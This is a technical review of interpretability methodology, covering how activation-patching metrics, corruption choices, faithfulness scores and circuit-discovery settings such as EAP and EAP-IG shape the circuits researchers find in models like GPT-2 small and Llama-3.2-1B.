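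With noise corruption, the correct name still had a probability of 0.13, which left more room for it to fall, and probability revealed both negative heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and revealed neither head, but the logit difference still showed both. KL divergence can also miss negative heads. In a further test that replaced only the first two names with random ones, KL missed both heads, while the logit difference found them.

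Small starting probabilities can also inflate a score. A measure from earlier work on arithmetic divides the change in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. This starting probability is usually tiny when the corrupted prompt uses different numbers, and Zhang and Nanda found that dividing by it produced an extremely pronounced peak in GPT-J.

### The type of corruption

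How the prompt is corrupted can matter as much as which metric is used. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five MLP layers at the last subject token, corrupting the prompt with noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while swapping in a different subject gave hardly any peak. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, by contrast, swapping the numbers gave effects up to four times as concentrated as noise did. On multiplication, the two kinds of corruption gave nearly matching results.

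Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise damages the model's mechanism as well as removing information, because such inputs never appeared in training. On clean IOI prompts, the name mover heads give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping a name moves this attention to the other name. Noise splits it between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), which no ordinary prompt seems to do. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers the whole logit difference after a swap (a normalised score of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). They call this evidence tentative and recommend swapping wherever a suitable substitute exists.

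*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from four kinds of damage to prompts. Two of them, dropped words and inserted distractors, change the number of tokens, which makes position-by-position patching impossible. The paper therefore uses that method only for replaced words and misspellings.

Swapping also requires choosing which token to swap. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name identifies three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Corrupting the other two names identifies all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads, at least when the measure is the logit difference. The two choices measure different things, since changing the second mention traces information about which name is repeated, while changing the other two traces information about what the names are. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026)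 makes this choice explicit in a letter-counting task. For "The number of a's in apple is", it changes the word, the letter or both, and each change alters the correct count.

### Window size

Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than restoring each one separately and adding up the effects. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall, corrupting the input with noise and measuring probability, as Meng and colleagues had. Joint patching gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 layers and 1.59 times for 10. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak.

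They suggest that joint patching may stop corrupted information from passing between the layers in the window, or that the layers may together carry out a step that none performs alone. Measuring the effect as a probability could also contribute. Suppose two patches each add 2 to a logit difference of −4. In the two-token case, each alone raises the probability by 0.10, which sums to 0.20, but together they raise it by 0.48. The joint effect is more than twice the sum even though the layers don't interact in this example. This can't be the full explanation, since joint patching typically gave peaks at least 20% higher across the measures they tried.

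A peak from a five-layer window is therefore evidence about the whole window rather than its central layer. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the effects are too small to see.

### Noising, denoising and the use of several measures

All of these experiments restore clean activations in a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this "denoising" and the reverse "noising". Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour.

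They illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Noising reveals the head, the neuron and both word vectors, because corrupting any of them prevents the correct answer. Denoising reveals only the neuron. Its clean activation already reflects everything computed before it, so restoring it alone brings back the answer. One late component can therefore have a denoising score of 100% even when the circuit has many earlier parts.

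Noising can instead understate importance. If a head contributes X to the logit difference and its backups make up 0.7X when a researcher disrupts it, the measured effect is 0.3X. The 0.7 figure comes from earlier work on such compensation.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring by patching one component at a time, with prompts that differ in a single respect. To confirm a circuit, they recommend noising everything outside it, with prompts that vary every property the circuit is supposed to handle. They also advise computing several measures, since each takes little compute compared with running the model. Agreement between measures is stronger evidence than any one of them, and when the measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Accuracy is useful for confirmation but can mislead in exploration, because it changes only when a component happens to push the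 right answer past the threshold.

Logit difference can also give false positives. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the model lowers that answer's logit and raises the score. With the factual-recall averages, damage that made the two answers equally likely would move the logit difference from −6.85 to 0, halfway to the clean value of 6.85. The patch would score 50% without restoring any knowledge. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two answers separately.

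### How later work has applied and revised the advice

*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, cites both papers and guards against this error. It counts a change of answer only if the two permitted answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30, so a patch that spreads probability across the vocabulary doesn't count. It also reports a graded score based on the logit difference, but doesn't apply the threshold to that score.

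Counts of changed answers can also be hard to reproduce. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports that small numerical differences between graphics processors could change the selected answer when two options were nearly tied. It therefore keeps only examples in which the chosen option leads the next by at least 0.10 in probability, both before and after the persuasive text. This makes the results more repeatable, but they exclude near-ties.

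Zhang and Nanda advised against probability in general. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, report both logits and probabilities for multiple-choice questions. They use logits to reveal components that demote an answer. Probabilities show whether an answer is near the top of the whole vocabulary, and whether a change is specific to that answer or affects every token. Reporting both is a reasonable amendment to Zhang and Nanda's advice, since the right answer's probability would make the destructive patch above obvious.

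*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, and points out that this doesn't work with KL divergence. In the unpatched clean run, KL is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is also 0 and every component would seem irrelevant. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) avoids this problem by averaging gradients over blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) argues for using KL in this setting because researchers commonly judge the finished circuit by KL too. But if researchers select and evaluate a circuit with the same metric, a good score is weaker evidence for the circuit.

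The other problem is that computed KL values can be infinite. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, for example with the small model Pythia-160M. In theory softmax gives every token a positive probability, but a computer rounds a small enough one to zero, and the KL formula then divides by zero. This happened in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Working with log-probabilities throughout would normally prevent it, so the fault is in the computation rather than in KL divergence itself. Wu and colleagues left KL out of their main results, though the KL experiments they completed led to similar conclusions.

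The measures sometimes agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares KL with a measure of similarity between internal vectors on an instruction-following task in Llama-3.1-8B, and finds that the two give nearly identical maps of important heads and neurons. The comparison is visual and covers one task. The agreement is evidence for where the important components are, but not for the size of any score.

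### What the logit difference leaves uncalibrated

The logit difference has no upper limit, and a given value doesn't correspond to a fixed level of performance. On the factual prompts, GPT-2 XL has a logit difference of 6.85 and gives the right answer a probability of 49%. On IOI, GPT-2 small has a logit difference about half as large, 3.56, but nearly the same probability, 48%. The logit difference depends only on the two tokens it compares, and on both tasks other tokens receive much of the probability.

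The logit difference also depends on which wrong answer is used. If a model's logits for Paris, Rome and Kyoto are 15, 11 and 8, the difference is 4 against Rome and 7 against Kyoto. Swapping the prompt provides a natural wrong answer, but adding noise does not, so Zhang and Nanda reused the one from the swap. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead compares the right option's logit with the mean over all four options. In free-running text, the right token is unclear too. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) study interventions that make a model refuse or comply. At each position, they compare the top token with the intervention to the top token without it, skipping positions where the two match. The pair of tokens can therefore differ between the positions they average over.

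Logit differences need even more care when a task has many right answers. For prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", Zhang and Nanda add up the logits of the 54 two-digit endings above 45 and subtract the logits of the 45 endings below it, counting 00. Adding 1 to every logit would raise this score by 9 without changing the model's predictions. Wu and colleagues use a difference in probabilities for such tasks, which avoids this problem.

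Logit differences are also hard to compare across models because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, models often have different logit scales. Doubling every logit doubles the logit difference without changing the model's top-ranked token. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the score by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. *A Implies B* (2024) calls its version "calibrated" and aims for magnitudes between 0 and 1, but *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that such scores can still fall outside that range.

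The Mamba study also handles prompts the model gets wrong, where a higher score could mean a more wrong model. It divides by the absolute value of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This corrects the direction, but the intact model no longer always scores 1. If the clean run favours the right name less than the corrupted run does, the intact model scores −1. With one such prompt in ten, its average would be 0.8 instead of 1. Very small gaps cause a separate problem, because dividing by them can make scores very large.

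Even a well-behaved normalised score needs to be compared with the effect of arbitrary interventions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) makes this comparison for a related method, which adds a vector to a model's activations and measures how its answers on risk-taking and personality tests shift. On one test, the spread of these shifts was 0.16 for a Ministral model and 1.60 for a Qwen model. Random directions also shifted the Qwen model's answers more than the Ministral model's, so the study divides each effect by the spread that random directions produce in the same model on the same test.

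This put the models on a common scale for three of the four tests. On the fourth, the DOSPERT questionnaire, a model's response to random directions poorly predicted its response to the fitted vectors. The ratio between the spreads of these two responses ranged from 8 in an OLMo model to 47 in a Llama model. The study offers no confident explanation for this and treats results that pool the models on DOSPERT as its weakest.

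## Extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts

When Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit one prompt at a time, it recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the full model's logit difference on several prompts. A circuit with a modest error can score this high because the score divides by the full model's logit difference, which can be close to zero on a single prompt. If the full model's logit difference is 0.002 and the circuit's is 0.5, the score is 25,000%, but the gap between them is about 0.5, close to the gap of 0.46 that produced the original score of 87%.

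The middle half of the scores still covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so a handful of near-zero results can explain only part of the spread. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts. Wu and colleagues, who studied the same kind of variation in 2026, consider it largely benign.

### Averaging before or after dividing

The original 87% is a ratio of means, while the higher score that Miller and colleagues got by dividing prompt by prompt is a mean of ratios. Three invented prompts show how far apart the two can be:

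| | Full model | Circuit | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 90% |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 80% |
| Prompt 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1.0 | 1,100% |
| Sum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | |

The ratio of means is 100%, the mean of ratios is 423%, and the median prompt scores 90%. Prompt 3 accounts for most of the 423%. The 100% is misleading too, because the circuit doesn't match the model on any prompt. Its overshoot on prompt 3 exactly cancels its combined shortfall on the other two.

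The ratio of means is also an average of the single-prompt ratios, weighted by each prompt's share of the model's total. Here the weights are 56%, 42% and 1.4%. The two methods therefore differ in how much they count a prompt on which the model barely prefers one answer.

The order of averaging can also determine which circuit a researcher reports. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models compute arithmetic but fail to validate it, uses the mean of ratios. Its search starts with the highest-scoring edges, adds 20 at a time and stops when the score is between 99% and 101%. With the three prompts above, the search would stop under a ratio of means but continue under a mean of ratios.

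*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* also averages the ratios, on the intuition that a circuit should capture the same proportion of the behaviour on as many examples as possible. A mean is a poor measure of this, since one prompt can outweigh all the others. The share of prompts that score between, say, 80% and 120% would be a better one.

Outliers also make a mean of ratios hard to reproduce. In a test set of 200 prompts, a single score of 25,000% adds 125 percentage points to the mean. Rai and colleagues estimate the sampling error for test sets of this size by drawing 2,000 pairs of resampled sets and computing the same circuit's faithfulness on each set. Their noise floor is the 95th percentile of the absolute differences between paired scores. This check would expose an unstable mean, because about 37% of the resampled sets would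 omit the outlier.

### Unfaithfulness on the subject-verb agreement task

Wu and colleagues' main example uses subject-verb agreement, a task in which the model has to continue a sentence with a verb that matches the subject in number. The clean prompt "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb, and the corrupted prompt "The books on the table" calls for a plural one. Their output measure M is the total probability of the verbs that fit the clean prompt minus the total probability of those that fit the corrupted prompt.

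The full model's effect, Q, is M on the clean prompt minus M on the corrupted prompt. To get the circuit's effect, Q′, they run the clean prompt while holding every edge outside the circuit at its activation from the corrupted run. They then use three measures, all of which are better when lower:

- Unfaithfulness: U = |1 − Q′/Q|.
- Unnormalised unfaithfulness: U′ = |Q′ − Q|. This is the gap itself, so U = U′ / |Q|.
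- Pessimistic unfaithfulness: the highest U among the circuit and all the larger circuits that the same method finds for the prompt. The unnormalised measure has a pessimistic form too.

If the model's effect is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.4, then U′ is 0.1 and U is 0.2. If the effects are 0.01 and 0.11, U′ is still 0.1 but U is 10.

In GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness (U) varies erratically with circuit size on one prompt, which Wu and colleagues call sample 78. The prompt has the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]", and the corrupted version makes the first noun singular. A circuit of 31 edges has a U of 0.267, but with more edges U rises to about 80. At a target size of 826 edges, U is about 20, while most prompts of the same form have low scores. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so the variation doesn't come from forcing one circuit to fit them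 all.

M is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and U′ can't exceed 2. U can therefore reach 80 only if |Q|, the size of the model's effect, is at most 0.025. So changing the subject between singular and plural hardly affects GPT-2 small's choice of verb on this prompt.

Adding edges can make the score worse because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a single prompt tests the circuit at only one point. A small circuit can match the model's output on one prompt by accident, just as two different curves can cross at a point. A larger circuit may be closer to the model over the whole task and still match it less closely on that prompt.

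The pessimistic measure treats the 0.267 as luck and gives the 31-edge circuit a score of about 80. Scores never get worse as the circuit grows, which makes trends easier to see. But a circuit's score can reflect the faults of larger circuits that nobody is proposing, and in practice it depends on which sizes the researcher tried.

### Why weak effects get the worst scores

Wu and colleagues then compared prompts using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 to 1. Pessimistic unfaithfulness correlated negatively with |Q|, so prompts with weaker effects tended to have worse scores. This correlation proves little by itself, because |Q| is the score's denominator. However, the pessimistic unnormalised gap correlated positively with |Q|. Prompts with weak effects tended to have smaller gaps, so their extreme scores come from dividing by a small |Q|.

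The pattern generally held in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on subject-verb agreement, IOI and a year-comparison task. Many of the correlations weren't significant, which Wu and colleagues attribute to templates where every prompt soon reaches a low unfaithfulness. On the year task, the gap first grew with the effect and then shrank. Wu and colleagues therefore excluded prompts beyond the first 70% of each template's range, so the positive correlation is weaker evidence about strong effects than about weak ones.

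If a circuit captured the same share of the effect on every prompt, U would be the same on all of them, however weak the effect. Wu and colleagues explain why it doesn't with a mechanism they call selective contribution scaling:

1. Score each edge by its contribution to Q on one prompt. For any set of edges that is necessary and sufficient to produce the output, these scores add up to Q.
2. Rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores.
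3. Compare a prompt that has a weak effect with one that has a strong effect. On the strong prompt the top edges contribute much more, while the many low-ranked edges contribute only slightly more.
4. The low-ranked edges therefore hold a larger share of the total score on the weak prompt.
5. A circuit with a fixed number of edges keeps the top ones, so it leaves out a larger share on the weak prompt and gets a worse score.

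They found the expected rank correlation at each link, and compared sample 78 with sample 79, which has the same template and a much stronger effect. They also related the mechanism to sparse coding, the idea in neuroscience that a few specialised units respond strongly to a given stimulus. The evidence is correlational, so it is consistent with the mechanism but does not establish it.

If edges' contributions simply add up, an unfaithfulness score (U) above 1, such as 80, requires some edges to oppose others. If every edge pushed in the same direction, even an empty circuit would score only 1. Suppose the omitted edges contribute −0.10 on both a strong prompt and a weak one. On the strong prompt, the circuit's edges contribute 0.50, so the model's effect is 0.40 and U is 0.25. On the weak prompt, the circuit's edges contribute 0.11, so the model's effect is 0.01 and U is 10.

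The gap is 0.10 on both prompts, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that the circuit is no worse on the weak one. But the omitted edges are why the model barely favors one answer over the other on that prompt, so an explanation of that behavior would have to include them.

### Whether the spread is harmless

Wu and colleagues advise against comparing unfaithfulness between prompts, since a higher value doesn't show that one prompt's circuit is less adequate than another's. They still consider the measure useful for tracking how a circuit improves as it grows. Miller and colleagues instead hold that a good circuit's scores should vary little between prompts. If some prompts score far above 100% and others below 0%, the circuit's average may be partly the result of errors that cancel out, as in the three-prompt example.

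Small denominators explain the scores in the tens of thousands well, but they are a much weaker explanation for a wide range among the middle half of the prompts. Miller and colleagues also found large variation in the docstring circuit when they measured the probability of the right answer, which involves no division. But the full model gets only 56% of those prompts right, so its own probabilities presumably vary a lot too, and the circuit's variation could reflect the model's.

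One could decide between the readings by checking how large the unnormalised gaps are on prompts with ordinary effects, and whether the circuit favours the same answer as the model when the model scores the possible answers almost equally. If the gaps are small and the answers usually match, the variation comes mostly from the formula. Large gaps in both directions on prompts with ordinary effects would support Miller and colleagues.

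In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether a circuit picks the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On new IOI prompts, the hand-found circuit had a ratio-of-means faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation. It agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of its errors. They allowed only two possible answers, so the circuit chose the right name on the remaining errors, and random guessing would have reproduced about half of the errors.

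This comparison involves no division, but prompts where the model's two leading answers are nearly tied could still distort it. A small gap is enough to change the choice on these prompts, and errors may be concentrated among them. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched errors with right answers that the model had preferred by similarly small margins.

Matching removed the apparent problem for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The circuit agreed with 80.0% of all the model's right answers and 54.9% of its errors, but with only 46.7% of the matched right answers. It was unreliable on close calls in general, which fits the benign reading. But on IOI, all the circuits tested still did worse on errors after matching.

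They then looked for what the hand-found IOI circuit was missing. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of the full model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on a separate test set, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size and a constant push towards the wrong name both did less well. In one example, the restored heads changed the circuit's answer from Sara to Courtney, the wrong name that the full model gave.

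For IOI, at least some of the disagreement on single prompts comes from parts of the model that the circuit leaves out. This omission matters little if the circuit is supposed to explain how the model succeeds, since GPT-2 small made only 225 errors on the 26,000 test prompts, but it is serious if the circuit is supposed to explain everything the model does on the task. The experiment also leaves the range among the middle half of the prompts unexplained, because the circuit and the model can make the same choice with gaps of different sizes. Plotting the circuit's unnormalised gap against the model's logit difference for each prompt would address this directly.

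### Remedies and what each one hides

Researchers have several ways to keep extreme ratios from dominating a result. Applied to the three prompts at the start of this section, they give quite different answers:

| Remedy | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Drop prompt 3 and average the other ratios | 85% | The prompts on which the model is nearly indifferent |
| Take the median ratio | 90% | How bad the scores are away from the middle |
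| Average the absolute gaps | 0.67 logits | How large the gaps are relative to the effect |
| Weight by effect size (the ratio of means) | 100% | Errors on weak prompts, and errors that cancel |
| Limit each prompt's score to between 0 and 1, then average | 57% | How far off the worst prompts are |

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, dropped prompts with small denominators from an activation patching test. They generated 256 pairs of prompts in which Qwen2.5-7B had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence, and kept 229. Dropping pairs this way is reasonable when testing whether a patch restores a difference between two runs, since the dropped pairs had little difference to restore. It is less suitable when a circuit is meant to explain cases where the model only slightly favors one answer. The cut-off is another analysis setting,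 and the result should be reported with the number of prompts removed.

A median needs no cut-off for extreme scores, but a circuit can fail completely on 40% of the prompts and still have a median score of 100%. Miller and colleagues also report the interquartile range, which would reveal such a failure.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* takes the absolute or squared gap between the model's score and the circuit's on each prompt, then averages the gaps across prompts. This avoids division, and errors in opposite directions can't cancel. But a gap of 0.67 logits is hard to interpret without knowing the model's typical logit difference. If gaps grow with the size of the effect, the prompts with the strongest effects also contribute most to the average.

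Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means because discovery methods usually add up each edge's scores over all prompts, and so are designed to explain the total effect. The ratio of means also gives less weight to prompts with weak effects, which they consider right because the high unfaithfulness on those prompts is an artifact. But their formula adds up signed gaps, so positive and negative gaps cancel, and the unfaithfulness in the three-prompt example is exactly 0. An analyst can keep the weighting and avoid the cancellation by adding up the absolute gaps and dividing by the model's total effect. In the example this gives 2.0 / 7.1, an error of 28%.

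To avoid extreme scores, Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, limit the scores of circuits that explain the answer to one particular question. Their score is 1 − U, or 0 if the unfaithfulness U is above 1. They illustrate it with multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, measuring the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

On one question, the model's value is −0.04 and the circuit's is 0.10. The ordinary normalised score is 2.15, mostly because the model's effect is only 0.12. On another question, the model's value is 0.96 and the circuit's is −0.13, so the normalised score is −1.57. The limited score is 0 for both, although the circuit's value differs from the model's by 0.14 on the first question and by 1.09 on the second, where the circuit loses an answer that the model gave with near certainty.

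Miller and colleagues encourage researchers to report the worst case along with the average. Researchers who choose the worst case by its ratio are likely to pick the prompt with the smallest denominator. If they chose it by the unnormalised gap instead, they would find prompts like the one with a miss of 1.09.

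## How the settings of circuit discovery change the circuit found

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand. Many researchers now use circuit discovery instead, an automatic procedure that scores a model's edges and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Its settings can change which circuit it finds, before anyone measures how faithful that circuit is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) varied the settings and the prompts on three models. On the same model and task, two of their configurations returned circuits that shared 3 edges out of 35.

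### Edge attribution patching

The exact importance of an edge on one prompt is the change in an output measure M, such as the logit difference, when the researcher patches only that edge. Each edge needs a separate run, so scoring all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million patched runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates these effects from the gradient of M, which is the rate at which M changes per small change in what the edge carries:

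EAP(e) = Σᵢ [aᵢ(x₁) − aᵢ(x₀)] · ∂M/∂aᵢ

Here x₁ is the clean prompt, x₀ is the corrupted prompt, and the aᵢ are the numbers that edge e carries. According to Wu and colleagues, scoring all the edges together takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The gradient comes from only one of the two prompts. Wu and colleagues write the formula with the corrupted prompt and Méloux and colleagues with the clean one, so the choice of prompt for the gradient is already a setting.

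The estimate treats M as a straight line, so it can be badly wrong when M is curved. Suppose an edge carries the logit difference, M is the probability of the right answer, and the vocabulary has only two tokens. Moving the logit difference from −6 to 6 raises the probability by 0.995. But the probability curve is almost flat at −6, with a gradient of 0.0025, so EAP estimates a rise of only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

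EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the gradient over K points on the straight line between the two inputs:

EAP-IG(e) = Σᵢ [aᵢ(x₁) − aᵢ(x₀)] · (1/K) Σₖ ∂M(xᵏ)/∂aᵢ, where xᵏ = x₀ + (k/K)(x₁ − x₀)

The points xᵏ are blends of the two prompts' token vectors. In the example, the average gradient gives the correct answer, 0.995, when K is large. Wu and colleagues use 200 points, while Mueller and colleagues use 5 in MIB. Méloux and colleagues call this version EAP-IG-inputs and also test two variants. EAP-IG-activations blends the internal activations instead of the inputs, and "clean-corrupted" averages the gradients at only the two end points.

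### From edge scores to a circuit

Turning these scores into a circuit takes three more steps:

1. Combine each edge's scores over all the prompts, usually with a sum or a mean.
2. Keep the edges whose combined scores have the largest absolute values, up to a target number or down to a cut-off.
3. Prune the dead ends, which are edges that receive nothing from the rest of the circuit or pass nothing on to it.

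Combining scores across prompts can discard edges that matter. An edge that contributes +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half has a mean of 0 and is dropped, although it affects every prompt. A median also gives 0 to an edge that is active on only 40% of the prompts, however strong it is on those, while a sum keeps that edge.

Because the selection step either keeps an edge or drops it, a small change in scores can change the circuit. If two edges on either side of the cut-off score 0.050 and 0.049, a slightly different set of prompts may reverse their order, so that one replaces the other. Pruning can then change the circuit further, because removing one edge may leave its neighbours as dead ends, which are removed too. When Wu and colleagues asked for 826 edges on each of two prompts, pruning left 712 and 754.

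Méloux and colleagues describe circuit discovery as statistical estimation. Each edge has a true average effect over all the prompts that could represent the task, and the researcher estimates that effect from a sample of them. These estimates and the settings together determine the circuit. If a researcher reports a single circuit without any measure of spread, readers can't tell how much it would change with another sample.

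### How much edge scores vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact score of every edge in GPT-2 small on two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, to separate real variation from approximation error. In Greater-Than, the model is given the year a war started and has to complete the year it ended with a later one. The usual corrupted prompt changes the start year to one that ends in 01, so nearly every two-digit ending is allowed.

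The coefficient of variation of each edge's score (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) was often about 0.5 for exact scores. For EAP's approximate scores it often exceeded 1, so the approximation adds a lot of variation that doesn't come from the model's own behaviour.

The circuit depends on each edge's average score over prompts, and averaging reduces the effect of a coefficient of 1. With 1,000 independent scores, the standard error is about 3% of the mean, and with 100 it is 10%. Errors of this size won't push a strong edge out of the circuit, but they can easily reorder the weaker edges around the cut-off. The coefficient is also very large for any edge whose mean is close to zero, whether or not the edge matters.

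Exact scores were too expensive to compute for the Llama models, so the evidence for those rests on EAP-IG.

### Resampled, new and paraphrased prompts

Méloux and colleagues then measured how much the finished circuits vary. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts with replacement from the original set, ran EAP-IG on each, and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They repeated this with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. These are the mean overlaps:

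| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
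| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Reported average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

For two circuits of equal size, a Jaccard index of 0.561 means they share 72% of their edges. The index is lower than this percentage because each swapped edge increases the number of edges found in either circuit.

The averages of 0.561 and 0.799 cover different tasks. On the five rows that have all three results, the bootstrap average is only 0.43. The perfect score in the last row also deserves little weight, because the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small has a single edge under most configurations Méloux and colleagues tried.

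Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in wording, but it is hard to see how sampling noise alone could produce this gap. A bootstrap dataset and a new dataset of the same size should give averages with about the same spread, and paraphrasing should add variation. The circuits also differed in quality. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers) was 0.66 for the bootstrap circuits and 0.15 for those from new datasets. Some other difference between the datasets, perhaps their size, probably contributes. The low bootstrap overlaps are still evidence that the circuits are unstable, but the comparison between columns is much weaker evidence about the cause.

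Méloux and colleagues also report that circuits are less stable in larger models. The evidence comes mostly from IOI, because the bootstrap results have no Greater-Than row for GPT-2 small and that model's agreement circuit is very small. On IOI, the overlap is 0.67 in GPT-2 small and below 0.40 in both Llama models, but these models differ in much more than size.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. In the table, only the GPT-2 small circuit for subject-verb agreement passes. A fixed threshold is much stricter for small circuits. If two 7-edge circuits differ by one edge each, their index is 6/8, or 0.75, and they fail. Two 826-edge circuits can differ by 91 edges each and still pass.

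### Seven configurations on one model

Méloux and colleagues also tested the effect of the settings by keeping the data fixed and running seven configurations of the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each task, they compared every circuit with the median circuit, the most central of the seven. In the table, "patching" means that the replacement values come from the corrupted prompt.

| Configuration | Greater-Than: error | Edges | Overlap with median | IOI: error | Edges | Overlap with median |
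|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, patching | 0.20 | 23 | 0.417 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.286 |
| EAP-IG-activations, sum, patching | 0.20 | 17 | 0.098 | 0.69 | 12 | 0.125 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, median, patching | 0.20 | 10 | 0.086 | 0.69 | 6 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, sum, mean | 0.19 | 28 | 1.000 | 0.72 | 7 | 0.182 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, sum, mean by position | 0.41 | 33 | 0.298 | 0.82 | 6 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, sum, patching | 0.20 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.69 | 7 | 0.182 |
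| Clean-corrupted, sum, patching | 0.20 | 16 | 0.419 | 0.69 | 9 | 0.071 |

On Greater-Than, the circuit error is 0.19 or 0.20 in six of the seven configurations, but the overlap with the median circuit falls as low as 0.086. A researcher who looked only at the error would have no reason to suspect that these circuits differ or to prefer one over another.

The overlaps look less extreme as counts of edges. The index of 0.086 comes from a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 that share 3 edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained every edge of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.357. Three shared edges is also far more than expected by chance. In a graph the size of GPT-2 small's, random sets of 10 and 28 edges would share 0.009 edges on average, and in Llama's larger graph they would share even fewer.

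Méloux and colleagues attribute the overlap of 0.086 to two changes made together, from a sum to a median and from mean values to patching. Counting edges shows that the change to a median accounts for most of the difference. The circuit found with a sum and patching has 16 edges. Its overlap of 0.571 with the 28-edge circuit found with a sum and mean values is possible only if the larger circuit contains all 16, so changing the replacement value only removed edges. Replacing the sum with a median then gave a circuit of 10 edges, which included at most 3 of those 16. The choice between a sum and a median is not entirely arbitrary, since a sum finds the edges that contribute most to the total effect and a median finds those that matter on a typical prompt, but "the circuit for Greater-Than" could mean either.

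The Jaccard index can also be misleadingly low when one circuit contains the other. On IOI in the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B, the clean-corrupted method returned a circuit of 448 edges that includes all 7 edges of the median circuit, yet the overlap between the two is 0.016.

The IOI results in the table are weak evidence about the stability of good circuits, because these circuits are poor. An error of 0.69 means the circuit disagrees with the model on more than two thirds of the prompts. The circuits for subject-verb agreement are also poor, with errors between 0.73 and 0.76, although their overlaps with the median circuit are higher, at 0.53 or more. On IOI in GPT-2 small, where the errors are between 0.10 and 0.14, three of the configurations return the same 20 edges, even though they include both the sum and the median, and both patching and mean values. The other estimators still find different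 circuits, and EAP-IG-activations shares only one edge with those 20.

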